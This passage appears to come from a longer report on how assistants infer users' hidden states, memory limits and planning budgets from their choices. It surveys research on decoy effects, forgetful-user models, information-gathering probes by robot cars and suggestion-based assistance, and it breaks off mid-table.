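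As in mice, people's departures from the best answer can come in runs. These data don't show that people have the disengaged states found in mice, or that the typical lengths of spells apply to choices about evenings out. Every trial also had a correct answer that the researchers knew, whereas an assistant has to infer both the user's wants and their states from the same record of choices.

An assistant would also have much less data than Ashwood and colleagues did. They used only mice with at least 3,000 trials, because that was enough to recover the correct parameter values from simulated data. In a second task, where the states were harder to tell apart, they required 12,000. An assistant that sees one choice per evening would need more than eight years to collect 3,000, though one that sees hundreds of clicks a day could do so sooner. An assistant could also fit one model to all users'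 data and then adjust it to each user, as Ashwood and colleagues did with their mice.

### A state may not be a mood

Senne and colleagues note that the states have no inherent labels, and that "patient" is their name for one set of numbers. Conditions in the room may have caused part of the daily rhythm. In a separate test with six rats, turning off the lights made the flashes easier to see, and the rats were more accurate than at the same time of day with the lights on. Staff also had to enter the room during the light hours to feed the animals, which may have disturbed them.

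A tram strike or an empty bank account also lasts for days and then ends, so either fits the transition table as well as a low mood does. If the assistant can't observe the cause, it may do better to ask the user.

The number of states is also partly a matter of taste. In their first task, Ashwood and colleagues preferred three states because they were easier to interpret, although the score on unseen sessions kept rising slightly with a fourth and fifth. The fourth mostly divided the engaged state into two versions with slightly different leanings. Senne and colleagues found no clear best number and settled on four. Behaviour may also change gradually, and a model with separate states would cut that slow drift into pieces. For the 37 mice, Ashwood and colleagues compared their model with one in which the weights drift, and the model with separate states did better for every animal.

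The most serious difficulty for an assistant is deciding which state shows what the user wants. In the invented example, choices made in the normal mood reflect what the user wants, and the low mood distorts them. But suppose the user really likes staying in, and goes out with probability 0.9 only during long spells when friends pressure them. If those spells take up four fifths of the time, all the numbers are the same, and no record of evenings can distinguish the two accounts. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

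### When a worse option changes the choice

Some patterns in people's choices cannot be explained by any mood that is independent of the options on offer. Once everything hidden about a user at one moment is fixed, including their mood and passing whims, each option has a definite value. If option A is the best of A, B and C, it must also be the best of A and B, so adding C can take choices away from A but cannot bring it new ones. This holds for every hidden state, so adding C cannot make people choose A more often on average. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, gives the proof in one line. The proof also covers softmax, because softmax is equivalent to picking the option with the highest value after adding random shocks.

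Economists call this property regularity, and people sometimes violate it. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Joel Huber and others in which 93 people chose between two products, such as beers, that differed in price and quality. Two weeks later the same people chose again with a third product added, a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the original two. The share choosing the product that was clearly better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

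Douglas Wedell found the same effect with gambles. One problem offered an 83 percent chance of $12 (gamble A) or a 67 percent chance of $15 (gamble B), both worth about $10 on average. Adding a decoy that was worse than A on both counts, a 78 percent chance of $10, made people more likely to choose A. Adding one that was worse than B on both counts, a 62 percent chance of $13, made them more likely to choose B. In about a fifth of the pairs of problems that differed only in the decoy, people switched to whichever gamble beat it.

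Many psychologists took this as proof that people do not maximise value. Howes and colleagues reply that a value-maximiser should choose this way when mental arithmetic is unreliable. Multiplying 0.67 by 15 in one's head gives a rough answer, but it is easy to see that 83 percent is more than 78 percent. The ranking of the options is therefore useful extra evidence about which gamble is better, and a decoy changes that ranking.

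In a simplified version, someone knows only the rankings and expects chances and prizes to be unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with prizes rescaled). The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3. With three numbers, the largest averages 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the smallest 1/4.

| Gamble | Estimated value without the decoy | Estimated value with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
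| A: 83% chance of $12 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22 | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.38 |
| B: 67% chance of $15 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19 |
| Decoy: 78% chance of $10 | | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.13 |

The rankings favour neither A nor B until the decoy is added. A then looks twice as good as B, because the decoy's chance of winning falls between theirs, which suggests that B's is especially poor. Someone who had worked out the exact values would gain nothing from the rankings. In Howes and colleagues' full model, the decoy likewise has no effect when the arithmetic is perfect, but when it is noisy, a chooser who also uses the rankings earns more than one who doesn't.

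With three settings adjusted, the model matched Wedell's results to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also reproduced the lack of an effect when the decoy had a smaller prize than both gambles. When fitted only to the switches away from the gamble that beat the decoy, it predicted the decoy effect but overestimated its size. The explanation also requires that gambles with good chances don't almost always have small prizes. If chances and prizes offset each other so closely that all gambles are worth the same, the rankings carry no information about value.

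Other evidence gives the reply some support. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found that the decoy effect survives when one of the main options is somewhat better than the other but vanishes when the difference is large, as it should if people use rankings to settle close calls. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025), 302 people repeatedly chose among three shapes for a payoff equal to area minus price. The researchers varied how often the shape with a decoy was the best one. In the test rounds, people chose that shape about 48 percent of the time if it had never been the best in their earlier rounds, and about 60 percent if it always had. Participants had evidently learned to treat a decoy as a fairly weak clue to the best shape.

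Another explanation is attention. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), noticing either the decoy or the option that beats it brings both to mind, so adding the decoy makes the better option more likely to be considered. Attention is a hidden state, but here it depends on the menu, so the proof about regularity does not apply. An assistant that modelled moods but not the menu's effect on attention would have to attribute the extra choices of the better option to a change in what the user likes.

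The error may often be small. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) reviews several failures to reproduce the effect, including an experiment with films that found none. Its experiments suggest that the effect appears when the decoy is clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports that decoys shifted preferences by only about 1 percent in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain.

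An assistant that chooses which options to list should still be careful when the user likes two of them about equally. Suppose it lists a film, a concert, and a second concert that is worse and more expensive. If the user picks the better concert, that is weaker evidence of a taste for concerts than it seems. Offering only the film and the better concert on some other evenings would help show how much the worse concert had influenced the choice.

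## Inferring a user's limits of memory and thinking time

A hidden Markov model can show that a user's choices changed for a while, but not whether the user was forgetful or in a hurry. In computational rationality, the modeller instead starts by specifying a limit, such as poor memory, then works out the best behaviour for someone with that limit and checks which users behave that way.

*A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such models. The modeller specifies the outside world, the person's goals, and an "internal environment" of memory, perception and attention. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, then finds a policy that does about as well as those limits allow. The modeller fits the limits to each individual, compares the result with human data and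 revises the model.

Their running example is typing on a touchscreen. The simulated typist sees clearly only where it is looking, so it has to divide its attention between the keyboard and the text. The modeller doesn't write a rule for when the typist should check for mistakes, and can therefore change the keyboard layout and derive how the typing would change. This works only if the modeller has the typist's limits right. Chandramouli and colleagues warn that a misspecified model may fit the existing data well and still fail when the situation changes slightly.

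### A user who forgets

Zhu and colleagues used this approach to model forgetful users in a simulated T-maze. The user starts in a corridor with a room at the bottom and two possible goals at the top. An object in the room, such as a ball, shows which goal is correct, because the same object marks the correct end. The user sees only the three-by-three block of squares around them. Reaching the correct end earns

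1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed),

and anything else earns nothing, so it pays to be quick as well as right.

The user's memory limit is theta, the probability that the user loses any given sighting of the object from memory at each step. (In the assistance game, theta stood for what the human wants.) A default value replaces each lost sighting. With theta at 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 22 percent. If the user had also looked one step earlier, the chance that at least one of the two sightings survives would be 32 percent.

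Someone with a perfect memory can update their beliefs by combining the previous belief with the latest observation. This doesn't work for the forgetful user, because losing a sighting changes what they believe about the past. The model therefore recomputes the belief at each step from everything left in memory:

belief in situation s = (sum over all pasts ending in s of the chance of that past and of the remembered observations) / (the same sum over all situations).

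Roughly, a user who still remembers the ball knows where to go, and one who has forgotten every sighting is back to even odds. The user then chooses an action by softmax over the actions' values given this belief. Their actions can be sensible given what they remember and still look foolish to someone who saw the ball.

With theta at 0, the simulated user steps down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct end. At 0.4, they look for longer to collect more sightings. At 0.7, they see the object, set off, apparently forget it before the turn, and go back to check. At 1, they pick an end at random without looking.

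The reward explains the last case. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and reaching an end takes 6 steps if the user goes directly and 8 if they look first. A user with perfect memory earns 0.93 by looking first and an average of 0.47 by guessing. A user who forgets at once has to guess either way, so looking first lowers their average from 0.47 to 0.46.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each theta, so all these users know how forgetful they are, just as Beth correctly predicted that she would give in to doughnuts. The model doesn't include forgetful people who trust their memory. Such a person might glance at the ball once and leave, as someone with a perfect memory would.

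### Working out how fast the user forgets

An assistant watching the maze sees what the user sees and does, but not what they remember. To infer theta exactly, it would have to consider every way the user's memory could have decayed, and the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. Zhu and colleagues approximate the answer with a nested particle filter, which works like this:

1. List candidate values of theta, each with a weight.
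2. For each candidate, keep a collection of simulated memories.
3. At each step, add the new observation to every simulated memory and let it decay at the candidate's rate.
4. Compute the belief that each memory would produce, and the probability that a user with that belief would take the action just observed.
5. Give more weight to the memories that predicted the action well, and to the candidates whose memories did so on average.

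The procedure infers both how forgetful the user generally is and what they remember now. In an invented example, the user saw a ball three steps ago. A user who remembers it turns back 2 percent of the time and otherwise goes to the correct end, while one who has forgotten it turns back 60 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. The assistant first gives equal weight to three candidates, then sees the user turn back.

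| Theta | Simulated memories that still hold the ball | Predicted chance of turning back | Weight after the user turns back | Weight if the user goes straight to the correct end on the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 47% | 44% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 58% | 54% | 40% |

When the user turns back, the assistant can almost rule out a perfect memory, but it can hardly tell a memory level of 0.4 from one of 0.7. It is still 98 percent sure that the user has forgotten the ball at that moment, which may be all it needs to know to help.

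Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated users with theta values from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, watching each user for 100 steps over several trips through the maze. They measured error as the distance between the true theta and the mean of the assistant's posterior. Compared with the first step, the error had fallen by 90 percent at step 45 and by 95 percent at step 78. The final error was 0.0087 (standard error 0.0035). Most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips.

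In one run where the true theta was 0.4, for a while the posterior was split mainly between 0.4 and 0.6, because users with either value often behave alike. More observations then favoured 0.4. When the researchers made the users' choices much noisier, the filter learned more slowly and ended with a larger error.

The final error is so small partly because the assistant knew that theta was one of eleven values, so the error is close to zero once nearly all the weight is on the right value. A real user's rate of forgetting could lie between two candidates, or change when they are tired.

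### Remind, advise or stay quiet

Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that is given the goal's location. At each step, it can stay quiet with no penalty, remind the user of something they saw earlier for a small penalty, or tell them where to move for a larger one. Its reward is the user's reward minus these penalties. The assistant gets its beliefs about the user from the nested particle filter and is trained with reinforcement learning to choose which kind of help to give.

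The assistant learned to mostly leave users alone when theta was 0.3 or less. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some direct advice, and at 0.9 and above it relied more on advice. It reminded moderately forgetful users towards the end of a trip, just before the turn, when they had little time left to forget again. In the run shown for a user with theta at 1, it gave only advice, and only on the last step.

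Zhu and colleagues explain that such a user would forget a reminder immediately. In their equations, though, a reminder restores the sighting after that step's forgetting, so even this user would have the right belief for one move. Another possible explanation is that this user's policy was trained without any memories to act on, so the user may never have learned to use one.

The simulated users also believe every reminder, and they follow advice whenever they are unsure enough about what to do. Real users may ignore a correct reminder or be confidently wrong, and some cannot tell whether a suggestion is good. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) addresses this last problem.

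The assistant also knows how the maze works, what form the forgetting takes and what the user wants. Its inference depends heavily on knowing what the user wants. If it did not know the reward, it could not tell whether a user who went back to check the ball was forgetful, or remembered it and cared more about being right than about being quick. It also could not tell whether a user who never looked had no memory or did not care which end they reached. The maze study avoids this problem of separating wants from limits by fixing the wants in advance.

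### A memory test with people

A related system has worked with real users. In *Balancing the Mental Load*, Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel had 120 people play a bomb-defusing game. In each of twelve rounds, an agent decided how many wires to include in a sequence that the player had to remember.

The agent assigned a probability to each possible memory capacity from 3 to 10 items and updated these probabilities after each right or wrong answer. In its model, capacity rose in the early rounds as players got used to the task, dropped when the game became stressful halfway through, and declined near the end from fatigue. The baseline was a rule that added a wire after every correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row.

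Players made significantly fewer errors with the agents that tracked capacity, but some of this advantage may come from caution. The agent earned 100 points for matching the player's capacity, lost 10 for giving too few wires and lost 50 for giving too many. If the capacity were either 6 or 7, the agent would need to be about 58 percent sure it was 7 before giving 7 wires. The baseline kept adding wires until the player failed. So the lower error rate does not show that the agent's estimates of capacity were accurate. A version fine-tuned on players' data did not significantly outperform the one based on published psychology.

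### How long a user thinks

A user may remember everything relevant and still choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the number of planning steps as the hidden quantity and calls it an inference budget.

One objection to softmax is that it depends only on how good an option is, not on how hard it is to find. In an illustration of this, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. Its preferences and the value of each route haven't changed, so softmax can't explain the switch.

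In the new model, a person draws a budget n at each decision, from a distribution that describes that person or group. The probability of an action is

P(action) = sum over budgets n of P(n) × P(action after n steps of planning).

This would be slow to compute if the assistant had to plan afresh for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues therefore use "anytime" algorithms, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. A single run up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

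Suppose a user values a concert at 3 and a film at 1. The film is easy to find, but working out how to get to the concert takes four steps of planning. If the user plans fewer than four steps ahead on 70 percent of evenings, and picks the better option on the rest, they will choose the film 70 percent of the time. Fitting a softmax model with a beta of 1 to these choices would give the film a value 0.85 higher than the concert's. The budget model can correctly show that the user prefers the concert if the data also include evenings when the concert is easy to find, because this user always goes then. The assistant could then help by showing the user the route.

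### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44 percent of their moves in unseen situations, compared with 20 percent for softmax and 16 percent for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while fitting the softmax model gave about the same noise level for all five agents.

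This was a best case, because the agents planned the same way as the model. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from misjudging the rewards of the exits, but some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random. If the suggestion is even partly right, the assistant learned how far the agents looked ahead better than it learned what they wanted.

The second test used records of people playing 948 communication games, with 46,994 rounds in total. In each round, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more typical purple. The models had to work out the target colour from the speaker's words. Here a planning step is one step of reasoning about how the other player will interpret or choose words.

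| What the model adjusts for | Budget model | Softmax model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the players | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Difficulty of the colours | 82.7% | 83.5% |

A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3 percent, so the budgets barely improved prediction and sometimes made it worse. But they were easier to interpret than the noise levels. The weakest pairs seemed to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty instead, this reasoning appeared only in the hardest rounds.

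In chess, the budget is the number of steps in a search through continuations. The best existing approach kept the search length fixed and varied how closely players stuck to the moves people typically make. The budget model predicted 44.17 percent of moves when fitted by player rating, against 43.77 percent for that approach. Fitting by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed gave similar results. A network that imitated human moves without any search predicted 42.06 percent. With 12,040 test moves, the budget model's 0.4-point advantage over the fixed-length search is about 48 moves, roughly the sampling error in either figure. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because both models were tested on the same moves.

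The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The link with time is good evidence that the budgets measure thinking, but the link with the player's rating is weaker evidence because Jacob and colleagues used the same method of judging positions for every player. The model would assign a strong player who sees the right move at a glance the same budget as someone who had searched for longer.

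### Using the clock instead

An assistant can read how much time an online chess player has left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a move-predicting network, one of which was also given the clock times and the players' recent pace. The version with timing information correctly predicted 56.19 percent of moves, compared with 55.46 percent for the other. When players had less than 5 percent of their starting time left, its advantage grew to 2.45 percentage points.

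The clock mattered more for mistakes. Players this short of time blundered on 11.6 percent of moves, compared with 11.4 percent for the version with the clock and 9.5 percent for the version without it. When the researchers showed the version with the clock the same positions with plenty of time left, its rate fell to 9.0 percent. It had evidently learned to play worse under time pressure, rather than just to recognise the sort of position that tends to arise late in a game.

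A chess clock shows how much time a player has, but not how much they will use. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program to predict how long a person would think about each position, and made the length of its search proportional to that prediction. Over 7,483 games against 2,412 people, the program's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 points on the Elo rating scale, which runs from about 500 for beginners to 3,000 for the best professionals. This is a good match in strength, though a program can match a player's results without making the same mistakes.

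### What is a limit and what is noise?

Each model turns some of what softmax would call noise into a limit, and ignores other limits.

| | Forgetting model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit it infers | How fast sightings fade | How many steps the user plans |
| What the user does perfectly | Plans, given what they remember | Remembers |
| What lasts between decisions | A lost sighting stays lost until the user looks again or gets a reminder | Only the distribution of budgets |
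| What it leaves as noise | Random choice among actions | Random choice among actions, and the budget drawn each time |

The budget model draws a new budget for every move, so it cannot represent a player who is tired for a whole game. Adding a lasting hidden state, like the low mood in the earlier example, could fix this.

Suppose a user takes a wrong turn on the way to a concert. Under the forgetting model, they forgot the address. Under the budget model, they didn't plan the route far enough, and under plain softmax, they slipped at random. A reminder of the address would help only in the first case. An assistant with just one of these models would attribute every wrong turn to the cause in that model.

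In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) tested whether an observer can tell limits of memory apart from limits of thinking time. Their simulated planners uncovered rewards in a branching tree, at a penalty, then chose a path through it. The planners looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five rewards uncovered, giving six combinations. In trees two levels deep, the observer identified the right combination 17 percent of the time, no better than chance. In trees three, four and five levels deep, it succeeded 65, 80 and 88 percent of the time.

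The shallow trees were too easy to reveal either limit. An assistant that has only seen its user handle simple errands may likewise be unable to tell whether the user will forget something or fail to plan ahead on a complicated trip.

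## Learning about a user by acting and watching the response

An assistant can sometimes create a situation in which users with different hidden states behave differently, rather than only watching and waiting for one to arise.

Suppose a self-driving car is about to move into the next lane, where a person is driving alongside. While the car stays in its own lane, an attentive driver and one playing with a phone both keep the same speed, so the car can't tell which kind of driver is beside it by watching. If it edges towards the other lane, an attentive driver will slow down or speed up to avoid it, while a distracted one may not react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that finds such moves for itself.

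### How the car chooses a move

The car assigns a probability to each possible state of the driver, here "attentive" and "distracted". It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −(sum over states of probability × log of probability),

which is zero when the car is sure and, with logarithms to base 2, one bit at even odds. Its reward for a move is

H before the driver responds − H afterwards + lambda × the ordinary reward for driving well,

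where lambda sets how much safety and progress count against information.

In an invented example, attentive drivers slow down 90 percent of the time when the car edges over, and distracted drivers 20 percent. If the car starts at even odds, its probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82 percent when they slow down, and its probability that they are distracted rises to 89 percent when they don't. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to an average of 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits. If the car stays in its lane and both kinds of driver behave alike, it gains no information.

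The car predicts each driver's response by assuming that the driver takes the car's movements as given and maximises their own reward function. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general reward function from people driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning. They then modelled a distracted driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. This represents a lapse of attention as a difference in wants. It predicts the right behaviour here, but an assistant that took it literally would wrongly conclude that distracted drivers care less about avoiding collisions.

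The model also assumes that drivers react to the car without trying to influence it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, presents this as a deliberate simplification, because solving the full game between driver and car would take too much computation and would probably describe people badly. However, a driver who knew that the car was testing them might speed up just to look aggressive.

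In the user study, eight people drove in a simulator, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone, while the car probed them by edging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. They also encountered a comparison car that only avoided collisions and learned from whatever they happened to do. Averaged over both versions of the car, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing made the estimates more accurate for both groups. The differences were highly significant, but the analysis seems to have counted successive moments of the same drive as separate data, which would overstate the effective sample size.

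### The cost of a probe

When the driver turned out to be distracted, the car backed off. It returned to its lane, braked less, or reversed to make room at the intersection. But by then it had moved into the path of someone who wasn't looking, so the probe is most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to detect. Sadigh and colleagues chose lambda by trial and error and left safe probing as an open problem. They did not ask whether people would accept being tested, or whether a defensive driver might become aggressive in response.

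In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) measured the danger of probing in simulation. A robot car had to learn whether another driver was aggressive or conservative. They counted a near-miss whenever the two cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds. With plenty of room or at low speed, probing got the robot car to its goal sooner, and near-misses occurred in fewer than 2 percent of runs. When the cars were close together and the robot car was going fast, probing still saved time but caused many near-misses. At the intersection, the near-miss rate exceeded the 0.35 that an earlier study had found in ordinary city traffic.

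Their remedy was to multiply the reward for information by an estimate of how safe the move is. The estimate is

(0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n),

where n is the number of times a careful human driver made that move in a similar situation. A move that the expert never made keeps about 1 percent of its information reward, and one that the expert made five times keeps half. With this change, the car stopped probing at close quarters and had significantly fewer near-misses in all three dangerous scenarios. The rule treats whatever the expert did as safe, however, and the expert was one of the experimenters.

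An assistant that suggests an outing every day to find out whether its user's low mood has lifted may annoy the user. It has to weigh that annoyance against what it would do differently if it knew the user's mood.

### Probing a crowd

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to groups. The robot moves through a crowd and estimates three personality traits that affect how each person walks around others. It looks for the path that gains the most information in total about everyone it can see, with penalties for getting too close to people and for straying from its route. If it meets two people and already has a good estimate for one of them, it veers towards the other.

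A neural network predicts how people with each personality would walk, which makes planning fast. The robot needed 0.46 seconds per step for 30 people, whereas Ji and colleagues say the earlier method took about 0.3 seconds for one driver.

In simulations with 1 to 100 people, probing reduced the error in the estimated personalities by 29.2 percent on average, and the robot's remaining uncertainty by 79.9 percent. Probing helped most when few people were present. With a hundred people in a ring-shaped corridor, the error fell only from 2.13 to 1.85, because people who keep getting in each other's way reveal a good deal about their personalities without being probed.

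With five people in the ring, probing cut the robot's average uncertainty from 2.931 to 0.003, but cut its average error only from 2.834 to 2.195. The robot had become nearly certain of estimates that were still quite inaccurate. An objective based on information gain rewards certainty, but certainty is a good guide to accuracy only if the user model is right. Here the simulated people walked with some random variation that the robot's predictions left out. Part of the error also came from limiting the robot to a fixed set of possible personalities.

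Twenty real people then steered a dot through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds each. The robot's estimates correlated moderately (0.47) with a personality questionnaire. It correctly classified 14 of the 20 as "aggressive" or "shy", but calling everyone aggressive would have been right for 11, and the test included no passive robot for comparison. The same people also watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personality of highlighted figures. They were right 81.5 percent of the time when the crowd included a probing robot and 63.9 percent when the robot was passive, so the reactions it provoked helped human observers too. Four in five participants said that no figure in the game had behaved unacceptably, although the researchers had reduced the robot's tendency to interact for this test.

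### Suggestions that are hard to check

An on-screen assistant can learn about its user by making a suggestion and seeing how the user responds. But a refusal doesn't always mean the user dislikes the suggestion. A programmer may reject a large rewrite that would improve their code and accept a small patch instead, because checking the rewrite would take all afternoon.

In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, the probability that a user accepts a suggestion is

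P(accept) = sigma(kappa × [value gain − rho × g(distance)]),

where sigma(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The value gain is how much more the user would value the result than what they have now. The distance is the size of the change, and g converts it into the effort of checking. Rho is how heavily that effort weighs with this user, and kappa plays the part of beta.

The formula is softmax choice between accepting and refusing, plus a default answer that the user would give without thinking about the value. The odds that this default is yes are exp(−kappa × rho × g(distance)), so a larger change makes a default of no more likely. Thinking about the value multiplies these odds by exp(kappa × value gain), and converting the result to a probability gives the formula.

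Suppose a suggestion is worth 4 to the user, its distance is 4, g is the square of the distance, and kappa is 1. A user who finds checking effortless (rho = 0) accepts it 98 percent of the time. With a rho of 0.5, the user accepts it 2 percent of the time, though they would value the result just as much. An assistant that ignored the effort of checking would attribute the refusal to the user's tastes.

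The assistant can learn rho by making suggestions and observing whether the user accepts them. The table uses the same kappa and g, and assumes that a suggestion at distance t brings a gain of t. The last column shows the Fisher information, which measures how well one answer distinguishes nearby values of rho. It equals kappa² × g² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of acceptance.

| Distance and gain | Cost of checking if rho is 0.5 | Accepts if rho is 0.5 | Accepts if rho is 0.4 | Information about rho, near 0.5 |
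|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 3.03 | 4.6 | 17% | 34% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2% | 8% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3 |

At distance 2 the gain equals the effort of checking, so the user is equally likely to accept or refuse. The researchers call the line where the two balance the acceptance frontier. The most informative suggestion lies beyond it, near distance 3.03, where the user accepts only about 17 percent of the time. The assistant learns little from small changes, which almost anyone can check, or from huge ones, which almost everyone refuses. At the frontier, p × (1 − p) is at its peak, so it hardly falls if the assistant suggests a slightly bigger change, while g² is still rising. The information therefore peaks further out. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* proves that this happens whenever the effort of checking eventually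 outgrows the value gained.

Each refusal, however, teaches the assistant little. At distance 3.03, a refusal multiplies the odds that rho is 0.5 rather than 0.4 by only 1.26, while an acceptance halves them. Most of the information comes from the chance that the user will accept. The assistant also cannot know the best distance in advance, because it depends on rho and on how much the user would value the change.

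### Does it pay to plan for the answer?

The researchers tested several assistants on simulated users who followed the formula exactly. In the first task, a corridor splits into four branches and the user wants to reach the end of one of them. The assistant can make five suggestions and does not know which branch the user prefers. Accepting a suggestion moves the user to that place. With a high cost of checking (rho = 0.3), the assistants had these success rates over 200 runs:

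| Assistant | Users who reached their goal |
|---|---|
| Suggests the place with the highest expected value | 0% |
| Suggests places at random | 9.5% |
| Looks one step ahead, assumes a typical cost of checking | 20% |
| Looks one step ahead, learns this user's cost | 21.5% |
| Looks two steps ahead, plans for what the answer will teach it | 51.5% |
| Looks two steps ahead, does not plan for learning | 76.5% |
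| Looks two steps ahead, knows the user exactly | 99% |

The assistants that looked one step ahead kept suggesting the far end of a branch, six steps away, and users nearly always refused. Those that looked two steps ahead could first suggest a nearer place on the way. When checking took less effort (rho = 0.18), the assistant that planned for learning had no advantage over the better one-step assistant.

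In this task, the assistant that planned its suggestions as probes did 25 percentage points worse than one that didn't, though both updated their beliefs after each real answer. The task is therefore poor evidence for planning suggestions this way. The researchers say that users' answers were informative anyway, so planning for them was partly redundant. That would explain a tie, but not a gap this large.

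A second task isolates the benefit. The user has two possible goals, the preferred one worth 5 to them and the other worth 4. On the way to each goal is a stopping place, worth 1 if it leads to the preferred goal and −3 if it doesn't. The assistant can make two suggestions. With rho at 0.5 and kappa at 1, the user accepts the preferred goal 95 percent of the time and the other one 88 percent, so suggesting a goal first reveals very little. But they accept the right stopping place 62 percent of the time and the wrong one 3 percent.

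The assistant that planned for learning always suggested a stopping place first, and 81.5 percent of its users reached their preferred goal, compared with 55.5 percent for the assistant that looked equally far ahead without planning to learn. The average value to users was only slightly higher, at 4.73 instead of 4.54, because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one.

### Helping a stranger with unknown biases

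Users may also refuse good advice because they misjudge it. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski designed a "zero-shot" assistant, meaning one that helps a person it has never seen before with a new problem. The assistant doesn't know what the person wants or how they are biased. At each step it suggests an action for them to consider, which they are free to ignore.

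The simulated user first picks an action by softmax, then switches to the suggested one with probability

sigma(beta × [value of the suggestion − value of the user's own choice]).

Both values are as the user sees them. If the suggestion is worth 4 and the user's own choice 2, a user with a beta of 1 who sees both values correctly switches 88 percent of the time. If the user misunderstands the suggestion and thinks it is worth 1, they switch 27 percent of the time. After each response, the assistant updates its beliefs about the user's wants and biases together. To plan, it simulates many possible futures, each with a user drawn from its current beliefs, and so accounts for how much it would learn from the user's response to different pieces of advice.

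In one task, the user puts together a day trip from 100 places of interest. About half of the simulated users would not consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, from 18 interactions onwards, the assistant's users had better trips than users with any of the comparison methods, which included learning what the user wanted first and then planning the trip for them. Versions of the assistant that assumed everyone had the 500-metre bias, or that nobody did, performed significantly worse.

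In the other task, users decided how much of three products to make, using demand estimates that were too high or too low. They scored 123.7 on average alone and 185.5 with advice. A program that watched ten decisions and then took over scored 165.6, and one that knew the true rewards and made every decision scored 187.6.

Advice did well partly because users could reject bad suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski point out that this protection fails if a bias leads users to accept bad advice. They also tried an assistant that could change the trip directly. It outperformed the comparison methods from 8 interactions onwards, partly because it could add places that the user would have refused to consider. Adding them improves the trip only if the 500-metre rule is a bias. The simulation defined it as one, but a real user might dislike long walks.

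### How good advice can do harm

Even if every suggestion is the best possible action, the user can end up worse off than with no assistant. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show this with a two-decision example in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

Left alone, the user goes to a cafe near home, worth 0.5. They could instead walk to a tram stop. One tram from there goes to a concert, worth 1, and the other goes to an industrial estate, worth −1. The user doesn't know which tram is which and would pick one at random. The best plan is to walk to the stop and take the concert tram, so the assistant suggests each step in turn. The user follows each suggestion with probability alpha and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

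With probability 1 − alpha, the user goes to the cafe. With probability alpha, they go to the stop, where they take the right tram with probability alpha + (1 − alpha)/2. Being at the stop is therefore worth

(1 + alpha)/2 − (1 − alpha)/2 = alpha,

and the whole evening is worth (1 − alpha)/2 + alpha² on average.

| Chance of following each suggestion | Value of the evening |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
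| 0.25 | 0.44 |
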